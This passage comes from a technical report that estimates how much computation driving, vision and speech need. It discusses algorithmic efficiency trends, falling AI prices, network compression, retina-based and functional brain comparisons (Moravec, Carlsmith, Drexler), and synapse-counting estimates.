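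The 44-fold gain is also only approximate. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. They also made the newer networks' training steps shrink more smoothly, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

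Most later estimates are faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given ImageNet performance halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Another study with Epoch AI researchers, covering 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found a halving every 8.4 months. The ImageNet interval is very wide. Over five years, halving every 9 months reduces the computation needed about 100-fold, while halving every 25 months reduces it 5-fold and halving every 4 months reduces it more than 30,000-fold.

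Tadepalli also cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run, leaving only about 2.6-fold from changes that help at any scale. This should worry anyone estimating for a small computer, because a network small enough for a car or a hearing aid may have benefited much less than the largest language models did.

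An estimate that uses both adjustments can easily count the same progress twice. Later papers in the collection by Thompson and colleagues used both more computation and better designs, so a curve fitted to all of them overstates the effect of computation. When the team added the year of publication to the ImageNet fit, the exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5, and three years of better programs were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. (The halving times of 16 and 9 months imply factors of about 5 and 16 over three years.) With the programs of a given year, halving the error would therefore take about 46,000 times the computation. Six more years of progress at the same rate would reduce that to about 460 times. Starting from 12.1 and then adjusting for six years of progress gives an answer that is too low.

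### What falling prices show

The most recent evidence is in dollars. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it falls 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

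Cheaper chips, better utilisation and thinner profit margins all lower the price of the same computation, so a 13-fold fall in price doesn't mean a 13-fold fall in operations. Roodman and Bye don't separate these causes, but Gundlach and colleagues tried to for April 2024 to November 2025. They first looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year. The table applies their method to the models that offered the best value at the time of release.

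| Yearly improvement factor | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Part due to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Part left for better programs | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Prices for mathematics fell more than twice as fast as prices for science, but the remainder attributed to better programs is nearly the same for both. It is close to the 2.5-fold a year implied by the 9-month halving time, though the 90% interval for science runs from 1.5 to 6.8. It also depends on which models are included in the fit. Including every open model gives 0.85 for science, which would mean that programs got slightly worse. The remainder still includes any gain in utilisation, which lowers the price of an operation without reducing the number of operations.

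The price decline also slows as a capability ages. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices also fell faster at higher levels of performance, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

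None of these price benchmarks tests driving, object recognition or speech. Computers reached useful accuracy on everyday photographs years ago, so the slower rates are probably closer to correct for recognising them. It is reasonable to divide such a program's operation count by two or three, rather than 13, for each year since its release, over a span of a few years.

### Making an existing network cheaper

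An engineer who already has a good network can reduce the resources needed to run it without waiting for a better design. There are several ways to do this, and they save different resources.

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. For each photograph, the large network supplies a probability for every category, which contains more information than a single correct label. For a picture of a husky, it might give "wolf" a probability of 20% and "teapot" almost zero, from which the small network learns that huskies look more like wolves than teapots. Distillation reduces the operation count because the finished system runs only the small network.

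Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to the result, usually followed by further training to recover lost accuracy. Removing whole filters or channels leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any chip, but the saving from removing scattered weights depends on whether the chip can skip the zeros.

Low-precision arithmetic stores each number in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. The number of operations stays the same, but each needs less circuitry and fewer bytes from memory. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs 16 billion FLOPs per token regardless of precision, but its weights take up 16 billion bytes at 16 bits each and 4 billion at 4 bits. The Jetson T5000 robot computer reads 273 billion bytes a second, so it could read all the weights at most 17 times a second at 16 bits and 68 times at 4 bits.

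Methods that reduced a network's computation without losing much accuracy used to save only modest amounts. In 2020, Thompson and colleagues cited one method that halved a network's computation and another that reduced it eightfold for a particular language model, and judged both reductions small compared with the growth in the field's use of computation. Another method made a network's memory footprint 50 times smaller, but that doesn't reduce the number of operations by the same factor.

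On some chips, a shorter number format doesn't save time. The fruit detectors in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, for example, ran no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so it would have been wrong to estimate their speed by assuming it doubled.

Language models have done better. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU are a year or less behind the most capable models of any size. Distillation is probably part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from the effects of better designs and training data.

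### Why no useful lower bound is known

All these savings lower the amount of computation known to be sufficient, and nobody knows how much lower it can go. There are a few ways to look for a lower bound, but none gives a useful figure for driving, recognising objects or understanding speech.

A low output rate puts no upper limit on the computation a task requires. A driver's output is only 300 bits a second, counting three numbers for the steering wheel and pedals at ten bits each, ten times a second. But even a short answer can take a lot of computation, as factoring shows. RSA-240 is a 240-digit (795-bit) number that is the product of two primes. In 2019 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the primes after about 900 core-years of computation, the work one processor core would do in 900 years. At 2 billion cycles a second, that is nearly 6e19 cycles for an answer that fits in about 400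 bits, since dividing by one prime gives the other. The 900 core-years aren't a lower bound on factoring, because nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

The size of the input gives a very weak lower bound. If an answer depends on all n input numbers, and each operation combines two numbers, a program needs at least n − 1 operations. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the bound is about 150,000 operations. MobileNetV3, one of the smaller networks in use, takes about 460 million FLOPs per image, or 3,000 times as many. The bound does not apply if the program can ignore part of the image, such as when a program follows a white line by checking only a few rows of pixels.

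Memory can also replace arithmetic. A black-and-white image of 5 × 5 pixels has 2^25 possible versions, about 34 million. A programmer could work out the right answer for each in advance and store the answers in a table on a phone. Recognising an image would then take one look-up and almost no arithmetic. A lower bound on operations therefore means little without a limit on memory. At 10 × 10 pixels the table would need more than 1e30 entries, so nobody builds one for photographs. Carlsmith excludes such giant tables by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant. Programs commonly make less extreme trades by storing a result to avoid calculating it again.

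Thompson and colleagues explain that, according to learning theory, prediction error generally falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. A network with more parameters than examples must also grow fourfold. Training computation is proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters, so halving the error of such a network takes at least 16 times as much computation. The observed factor for ImageNet is in the thousands, which suggests that there is room for better programs. But the 16-fold minimum applies to training these networks, not to running a finished program that recognises a dog.

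Even a proven minimum for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a neural network's arithmetic, would not be a minimum for a task that uses it. The proof would cover arbitrary matrices, but a trained network's weights are fixed, and a fixed matrix may have a pattern that allows a shortcut. For example, the Fourier transform, which many speech programs use to split sound into frequencies, multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed n × n matrix. Done directly, this takes about n^2 operations, but the standard fast method takes only about n × log n. A network can also tolerate approximate products, and some programs, such as one that finds a white line by comparing neighbouring pixels, don't multiply matrices.

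## Comparing a program with the part of the brain that does the same job

In the 1990s no program could see, listen or steer as well as a person, so nobody could count the operations of one that did. Moravec instead looked for a small part of the brain whose job programs could already do, and scaled up from there. Carlsmith calls this the functional method:

whole-brain rate = rate of a program that does the part's job × (size of the brain ÷ size of the part)

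The formula works only if the program does the same job as the part of the brain it is compared with, and if the rest of the brain needs as much computation for its size as that part does.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina suited the purpose because neuroscientists understood it better than almost any other nerve tissue, and robot-vision programs did similar work. Light-sensitive cells called photoreceptors pass signals through layers of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, each of which sends one fibre along the optic nerve to the brain. Moravec took each fibre to report edges or motion in its own patch of the image. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, and the retina seemed to process about ten images a second:

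1 million fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated the whole brain at 1e14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Ten images a second is probably too slow. People can't distinguish separate frames that come faster than that, but they can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, as Moravec acknowledged in a 1988 book that Carlsmith quotes. Using 50 images a second would raise the estimate fivefold.

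The 100 instructions cover only edges and motion, and the retina does much more. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) describes about 40 types of ganglion cell. Some respond to motion in only one direction, some to approaching objects, and some to an object that moves differently from its background. Meister explains nearly all of these responses with one simple model. Each bipolar cell, an intermediate cell, computes a weighted sum of the recent light in a small patch. Its connection to the ganglion cell passes on positive results and suppresses negative ones, and the ganglion cell adds up the signals from many bipolar cells. Changing the weights changes what the ganglion cell responds to. The functions that Moravec left out therefore need more of the same arithmetic, but no operations that take more computation.

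The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate for the retina, which Carlsmith cites, comes to about 1e10 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure. Sarpeshkar allowed at least one multiplication, 12 times a second, for each of the retina's roughly 1 billion synapses, the connections between neurons.

### Scaling from the retina to the brain

The size ratio is even less certain than the retina's own figure, because "size" can mean several things. Carlsmith collected the alternatives:

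| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, starting from Moravec's 1e9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4,000–100,000 | 4e12–1e14 |
| Volume | 4,000–100,000 | 4e12–1e14 |
| Neurons | 1,000–10,000 | 1e12–1e13 |
| Synapses | 100,000–1 million | 1e14–1e15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4e12 |

The ratio for neurons depends on whether the count includes the retina's roughly 100 million photoreceptors. The ratios for mass and volume vary because estimates of the retina's size differ. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, while Sarpeshkar gave it an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres.

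Neither area can be right. A human eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so its surface area is about 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines well over half of the inside. A realistic area for the retina is about 11 square centimetres. With that area and either thickness, the brain is 3,000 to 9,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec's method should have given 3e12 to 9e12 instructions per second for the brain instead of 1e14.

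Anders Sandberg raised another objection to scaling by volume in a 1998 exchange that Carlsmith quotes. He argued that the volumes of different nerve tissues aren't comparable, because the tissues differ in structure and in the constraints on them, and he preferred to count neurons. He also warned that the retina is so optimised and so regular in structure that it could bias the result.

Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can replace a large neuron with smaller ones that use the same total energy and materials. Counting neurons would therefore exaggerate the retina's share of the brain. He added that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue because vision is so important. If so, his estimate is too high, because scaling by volume assumes that the whole brain does as much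 computation per unit of volume as the retina.

### The argument from Deep Blue

Moravec supported the estimate with Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. He rated Deep Blue's chess chips at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so closely matched.

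Nobody can measure that efficiency, and the computing power needed for such strong chess soon fell sharply. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10. Its opponents were well below Kasparov's level, but its performance rating was higher than any rating a human player has held. The program examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. The phone's processor ran at 528 million cycles a second, which is roughly 500 MIPS assuming one instruction per cycle.

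If Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, 500 MIPS for chess implies only 15,000 MIPS for the whole brain, nearly 7,000 times less than Moravec's estimate. His estimate of 100 million MIPS would require Kasparov's efficiency to be one part in 200,000. The match therefore doesn't support Moravec's estimate.

### Networks that predict the retina's signals

Neuroscientists can now test models of the retina against recordings. They keep a piece of retina alive in a dish, project images onto it and record the ganglion cells' spikes, the brief electrical pulses that travel down the optic nerve. They then train a neural network to predict the spikes from the images.

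In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of photographs that changed every second and jittered in between, as images on the retina do because the eye is never quite still. They trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict each ganglion cell's firing rate in steps of 10 milliseconds. A ganglion cell's response varies even when the same images are repeated, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. On images it hadn't been trained on, the network came close to that limit.

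The network also reproduced several functions missing from Moravec's estimate, although the team had trained it only on natural scenes. When they gave it a moving bar, its model cells anticipated the motion. When they gave it a regular series of flashes with one missing, the model cells responded to the missing flash. The network's input covers only the last 400 milliseconds, so it can't reproduce the retina's slower adjustments to changes in light.

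*Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty, Merel and colleagues, 2017) modeled primate cells, which are a better guide to the human retina. It used recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Carlsmith reports that they captured about 80% of the explainable variance, which is the variation in a cell's activity that depends on the image rather than on noise.

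Carlsmith wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and interviewed Stephen Baccus, the senior researcher on the salamander work. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the network's operations layer by layer. The input is 50 × 50 pixels at 40 time steps, and each 10-millisecond prediction takes:

- first layer: 36 × 36 positions × 8 channels × (40 × 15 × 15 MACs) × 2 ≈ 187 million FLOPs
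- second layer: 26 × 26 positions × 8 channels × (8 × 11 × 11 MACs) × 2 ≈ 10.5 million FLOPs
- third layer: 26 × 26 × 8 MACs × 2 ≈ 10,800 FLOPs for each ganglion cell

At 100 predictions a second, one cell takes about 2e10 FLOP/s. A second cell costs hardly anything extra, because it can use the same first two layers. The estimate for a whole retina therefore depends on how many cells share them:

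| Ganglion cells sharing the first two layers | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e10 | 2e16 |
| 10 (a typical experiment) | 2e9 | 2e15 |
| 676 | 3e7 | 3e13 |
| 2,500 | 9e6 | 9e12 |

Carlsmith used the last row, which has one cell for each pixel of the input, and rounded it to 1e13. He wrote that he was unsure how to choose the number of cells. For the primate network, he estimated about 1e5 FLOPs per 0.83-millisecond step, or about 1e8 FLOP/s. He assumed a separate network for each cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina. That assumption probably overestimates the computation required, since Batty and colleagues designed their networks to share features across neurons.

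The salamander network uses about 9,000 times as much computation per cell as the 1,000 instructions per second that Moravec allowed for each fibre. A factor of 10 comes from making 100 predictions a second instead of ten, and the remaining factor of 900 comes from doing more arithmetic per prediction. The primate network uses about 130,000 times as much as Moravec allowed, and its shorter time steps account for a factor of 120.

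### Whether the retina needs that much

The salamander network seems to do more arithmetic than the retina's wiring requires. If each of the retina's 1 billion synapses performed one MAC every 10 milliseconds, the total would be 2e11 FLOP/s. The network-based estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s is 50 times that.

A different design could do much the same filtering with less computation. Each filter in the first layer multiplies 15 × 15 pixels at all 40 time steps, which takes 9,000 MACs. If the filter were a single spatial pattern whose strength changed over time, the program could apply the pattern once to each new frame and then combine 40 stored results. That takes 225 + 40 = 265 MACs, or 34 times fewer. With 2,500 cells sharing the network, the total would fall about fivefold. The program might lose some accuracy, because real cells don't fit this form exactly. The centre and the edge of the area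 they respond to can follow different time courses.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues did look for a small network in one respect. They tried different numbers of channels and chose eight, the fewest that came close to the best accuracy. In their review *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, Virgili and Marre (2025) report that networks seem to need at least three layers for natural moving scenes, while two are often enough for still images flashed before the retina. Deep networks are the most successful models so far, but other kinds sometimes predict equally well.

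Smaller models have come fairly close on the same salamander recordings. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) compared a convolutional network with networks whose internal state changes according to differential equations. The differential-equation networks had five to eight times fewer parameters and a lower average error. They were worse at timing the peaks of activity, and their correlation with the recordings was 0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the convolutional network. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in shape and timing.) Fewer parameters may not mean fewer operations, since a convolutional layer uses each weight many times.

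*Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction from Populations of Spiking Retinal Ganglion* (2026) covers the reverse task, reconstructing images from spikes, and reports similar accuracy from 18 network designs that differed more than a hundredfold in size. The amount of recorded data probably limited their accuracy. If the same is true of predicting spikes, the size of a network that fits the recordings is weak evidence of the size the job requires.

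Estimates based on today's networks may still be too low, because a model that predicted every retinal cell well, in dim light as well as bright, might need more computation. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a network's predictions for 36 retinal cells had a median correlation of 0.42 with the recordings, or 0.60 after a correction for noise. The model therefore captured only about 36% of the explainable variance for the median cell. The corrected correlation for the best cell was 0.89.

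### Predicting spikes and seeing edges

Moravec and the neuroscientists estimated the computation needed for different tasks. Moravec wrote that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons, which can ignore how each cell behaves. A network that predicts spikes has to match the timing of each cell's spikes to within a few milliseconds.

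An artificial retina for a blind person would need to produce realistic spikes, because the brain has learned to interpret them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister says that the obstacle for such implants is connecting electrodes to the right nerve fibres, not computation. A robot has no optic nerve to connect to, so it can use any representation of the image that helps with its task.

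A model can predict spikes well and still miss something important. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that missing a tiger hiding in the bushes might barely lower a model's correlation with the retina's response. On the other hand, reproducing a cell's quirks does not help a robot.

Image classifiers suggest that seeing takes less computation than predicting spikes. At a person's speed, EfficientNet-B2 needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to label colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. The salamander network needs about twice as much to predict spikes for a grey patch of 50 × 50 pixels, without identifying anything in it. Carlsmith thinks such classifiers probably do a fair part of the retina's work, such as finding edges, as well as much that the retina doesn't do. He was surprised that the functions Moravec left out would multiply the computation by 10,000 or 100,000.

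Scaling up the estimates from the spike-predicting networks by the ratios in the earlier table gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than the 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s he derives from counting synapses. Moravec's kind of estimate is more relevant to a machine that has to see, once corrected upwards for the functions it leaves out. Sarpeshkar's 1e10 FLOP/s for the retina is a reasonable middle figure.

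The rest of the brain may work differently from the retina. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can have tens of thousands of inputs, and that the cortex has much more feedback than the retina. Feedback may make it necessary to track the timing of spikes to within a millisecond. The retina also seems to learn less than other circuits. But Meister told Open Philanthropy that there is nothing particularly simple about the retina, and was sympathetic to scaling up from it to set an upper limit on the computation required. He expected human-level machines to need less than that limit, because the brain uses many noisy neurons where a computer can store one reliable number.

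### The visual cortex

The retina prepares the image, but people recognise objects mainly with the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. We can compare the visual cortex with an image classifier. In both, early stages respond to lines and edges, and later stages respond to curves and more complex shapes. Carlsmith cites a study in which a network trained only to classify photographs predicted 51.6% of the explainable variance in the responses of V1, the first area of a monkey's visual cortex. A network trained directly on recordings of those responses predicted 49.8%.

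Classifying pictures is a small part of what the visual cortex does. It also helps people judge distances, follow movement and guide their hands. In mice, activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) changes with the animal's movements and with where it believes it is in a maze. V1 can also fill in the missing stages of an interrupted movement, which a simple image classifier doesn't do.

To turn the comparison into a number, Carlsmith made two guesses: what share of the visual cortex's capacity goes into classifying objects, and how much more computation EfficientNet-B2 would need to classify them as well as people do:

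whole-brain rate = 1e10 FLOP/s × extra computation for human quality ÷ share of the brain used

| | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the whole brain, by neurons | Extra computation | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 1e13–1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 1e15–1e16 |
| High | 1% of V1 only | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16–3e17 |

The factor of 10 has a physical basis, since the classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The factor of 100 is the extra computation needed for a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

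The choice of program matters as much as these guesses. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in a picture instead of giving the whole picture one label, takes 3e11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Using it instead would multiply the estimate in every row by 300, unless locating objects also uses a larger share of the brain than labeling a picture does.

Carlsmith calls the table's numbers very made-up, but takes them as weak evidence that 1e17 FLOP/s isn't far too low for the whole brain. A much higher figure would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1% of V1.

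### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler made a more ambitious comparison in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. The argument has five steps:

1. A program does a narrow task about as well as a person. Its cost at a person's speed is known.
2. A brain doing only what the program does would use at least a certain share of its total activity at that moment.
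3. The rest of the brain's activity is worth no more computation, unit for unit, than the activity in that share.
4. The computation equivalent to the whole brain is therefore at most the program's cost divided by the share.
5. For each of several different tasks, the answer is below 1e15 FLOP/s.

Drexler leaves the third step implicit, but the conclusion depends on it. This table lists his comparisons, and the last column gives the share of the brain at which the machine would only equal it.

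| Task and program | Cost at human speed | Assumed share of the brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (Google's Inception) | 1e10 FLOP/s | 0.1% | 1e13 | 0.001% |
| Transcribing speech (Baidu's Deep Speech 2) | 1e9 FLOP/s | 0.1% | 1e12 | 0.0001% |
| Translating a sentence a second (Google's translation network) | 1e11 FLOP/s | 1% | 1e13 | 0.01% |

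The main strength of Drexler's argument is that it works without exact shares of brain activity. To reject his conclusion for vision, someone would have to believe that the equivalent of Inception's work takes less than 0.001% of the brain's activity. If activity were spread evenly, that would be about a million of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Drexler considers anything below 0.1% hard to defend for the early stages of vision, since the visual cortex makes up about 20% of the brain.

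Drexler also used Moravec's retina estimate as a check. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the estimate implies 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, a tenth of the machine's capacity. Drexler thought the retina was probably more active per unit volume than average brain tissue, and suggested lowering the figure to below 1e13. Ray Kurzweil had made a similar comparison in 2005, using a program that locates sounds. According to Carlsmith's summary, the program needed 1e11 calculations per second and did the work of 0.1% of the brain, which implies 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

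The first step is uncertain because Inception matched people on only one collection of photographs, and people recognise many more kinds of object and cope better with unusual views. Doing only what Inception does, with the same weaknesses, might take much less than 0.1% of the brain. If human-quality recognition takes 100 times as much computation as Inception, as in the middle row of Carlsmith's table, the estimate from vision rises from 1e13 to 1e15 and Drexler's margin disappears, though his margin for speech is ten times as large.

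The third step is harder to test. All three programs recognise patterns or convert one sequence into another, and neural networks are good at both. Nobody had a program in 2019 that could run a household or make a scientific discovery, so Drexler couldn't check whether replacing the brain activity behind those abilities would take equally little computation. He deliberately left out the formation of long-term memories. The agreement between his examples is weaker support than it seems, because he used similar programs and similar guesses about the brain in all of them.

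### The share of the brain that a task uses

To estimate a task's share of the brain, a researcher usually first finds the share occupied by the region that handles the task, and then guesses how much of that region's activity serves the task. For speech, Drexler took the relevant cortex to be more than 1% of the brain and assumed that transcription uses the equivalent of 10% of it, which gives 0.1%. For vision, he multiplied 10% by 1%, which also gives 0.1%. For translation, he judged 1% plausible without first estimating a region's share.

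Even the first step is uncertain, because the visual cortex's share of the brain depends on the unit of measurement. Drexler put it at 10% to 20% of the brain's volume, while Carlsmith put it at only 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The shares differ because the cerebellum, a structure below the cortex that helps control movement, contains most of the brain's neurons in only about a tenth of its mass. Switching from volume to neurons can therefore raise a whole-brain estimate tenfold, even when the program and task stay the same.

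The second step has very little evidence behind it. Carlsmith tried to find some in recordings from V1. In the monkey study, only about half of the neurons responded reliably enough to the images to be useful. In those, the images explained about 28% of the variance, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

Replacing the 1% in the middle row of his table with the 7% would lower that row's estimate sevenfold. But the 7% measures how well a network predicts the cells' activity, not how much of their work goes into recognising objects. A network could predict a cell's activity because both respond to edges, even if the brain uses the cell's signal to guide a hand.

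There may be no correct share of the brain to assign to a task. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Meister told Open Philanthropy that he didn't expect anyone to succeed in assigning functions to pieces of the brain, because the regions are so heavily interconnected that a signal injected into one shows up in many others. His 2025 article makes the same point about the retina, where horizontal cells sharpen contrast and also help to process colour, so nobody can say what share of them is "for" contrast. If the division fails in the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system, it's unlikely to work in the cortex.

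The method also gives absurd answers for tasks that the brain does inefficiently. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is a single operation for a computer. Suppose a person needs five minutes to do it mentally and uses 10% of the brain. A program matching that speed would do one operation every 300 seconds, and dividing by 10% gives an estimate of about 0.03 operations per second for the whole brain. Drexler and Carlsmith avoid the problem by choosing tasks such as vision, which evolution had a long time to improve. This is sensible, but nobody knows how efficient the brain is at those tasks.

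The whole-brain figure is of little use for estimating how much computation driving takes. To get from that figure to a task, we have to multiply it by the share of the brain that does the task. For image classification, this only reverses the earlier division, since 0.1% of Drexler's 1e13 FLOP/s is 1e10 FLOP/s, the amount the program he started with uses. For driving, the share would have to be a new guess. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, a share of 0.1% gives 1e12 FLOP/s and a share of 20% gives 2e14 FLOP/s, and the brain comparisons offer no good way to choose between them.

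## Counting synapses, spikes and energy

The mechanistic method counts the brain's components and estimates how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the signals each one sends. It doesn't require knowing what each part of the brain is for. Carlsmith gives this method more weight than comparisons with vision programs, though he calls all of his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations.

Most of the signals pass between neurons. A neuron receives them mainly on branching fibres called dendrites, where they raise or lower the voltage across its outer membrane. At rest the voltage is about −70 millivolts. If it rises to about −55 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, which travels along another fibre, the axon, to synapses, where the axon meets other neurons. At each synapse, the spike can release a chemical that raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. The size of that effect is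 the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists often treat them as the main way the brain stores what it learns.

### The basic sum

whole-brain rate = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Whole-brain FLOP/s | 1e13 | 1e17 |

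The number of synapses in the brain is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay shortly after death. Most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 for each of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons.

The best evidence on firing rates comes from energy use. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the brain's energy supply limits neurons in the cortex to an average of 0.16 spikes a second. When he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

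Many older estimates for the brain are high because they assume that neurons fire faster. Nick Bostrom's 1998 figure of 1e17 operations per second assumed 100 spikes a second, and using Lennie's rate of 0.94 would reduce it to about 1e15. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10 spikes a second is possible, which would raise the top of his range to 1e18, but he considers 100 too high.

The lowest estimate, one FLOP per spike, covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough, since one study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information and other estimates are lower.

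The high estimate allows for details that this simple model omits. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose retina estimate uses a similar count, allows 40 FLOPs for the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith rounds this up to 100. Simple learning rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, take perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. More elaborate models, which keep new memories from overwriting old ones, might take up to 30 times as much computation as a model that gives each synapse a single weight.

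A car that runs a trained network doesn't learn as it drives, so an estimate for it could leave out most of the computation attributed to learning. But some changes in synapses last only a few seconds and may serve as working memory, which a driver needs.

The brain also has signals that bypass ordinary synapses. Some chemicals drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons, but they act slowly. Glia, the brain's other cells, also exchange signals with neurons. There are about as many glia as neurons, so they would roughly double the total if each took as much computation as a neuron. They probably take less, since the average one uses only about 3% as much energy. Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one neuron to the next, are harder to discount. They are less common than chemical synapses but work continuously, so a program might have to update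 them a thousand times a second.

### Scaling the sum to a task

If a task uses a tenth of the brain, the estimate for that task is 1e12 to 1e16 FLOP/s, with a logarithmic midpoint of 1e14. The tenth is purely an assumption, for the same reasons that the shares in the functional method were unreliable.

The Jetson T5000 robot computer is rated at about 5e14 dense 8-bit operations per second. That is 500 times the low end of the range and a twentieth of the high end, so the estimate is too wide to determine whether one such computer is enough.

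Memory would be a bigger obstacle for a machine that copied the brain's wiring. At one byte per synapse, a tenth of the brain's synapses would need 10 to 100 terabytes, while the Jetson has 0.128 terabytes. Programs that do useful work need much less memory. The speech model that Wang and colleagues ran has about 8 billion weights, which would take up 0.008 terabytes at one byte each.

### Calculating when a neuron fires

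The basic sum counts the computation needed when spikes arrive at synapses, but not the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires. The two amounts can be about equal. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while most programs update each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more.

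Carlsmith compares several models of a neuron:

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per time step | Time step | Whole-brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold used in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1e17 |
| Seven-layer neural network | about 2e7 | 1 ms | 2e21 |
| Detailed simulation of the neuron's branches | perhaps 1e10 | 1 ms | 1e24 |

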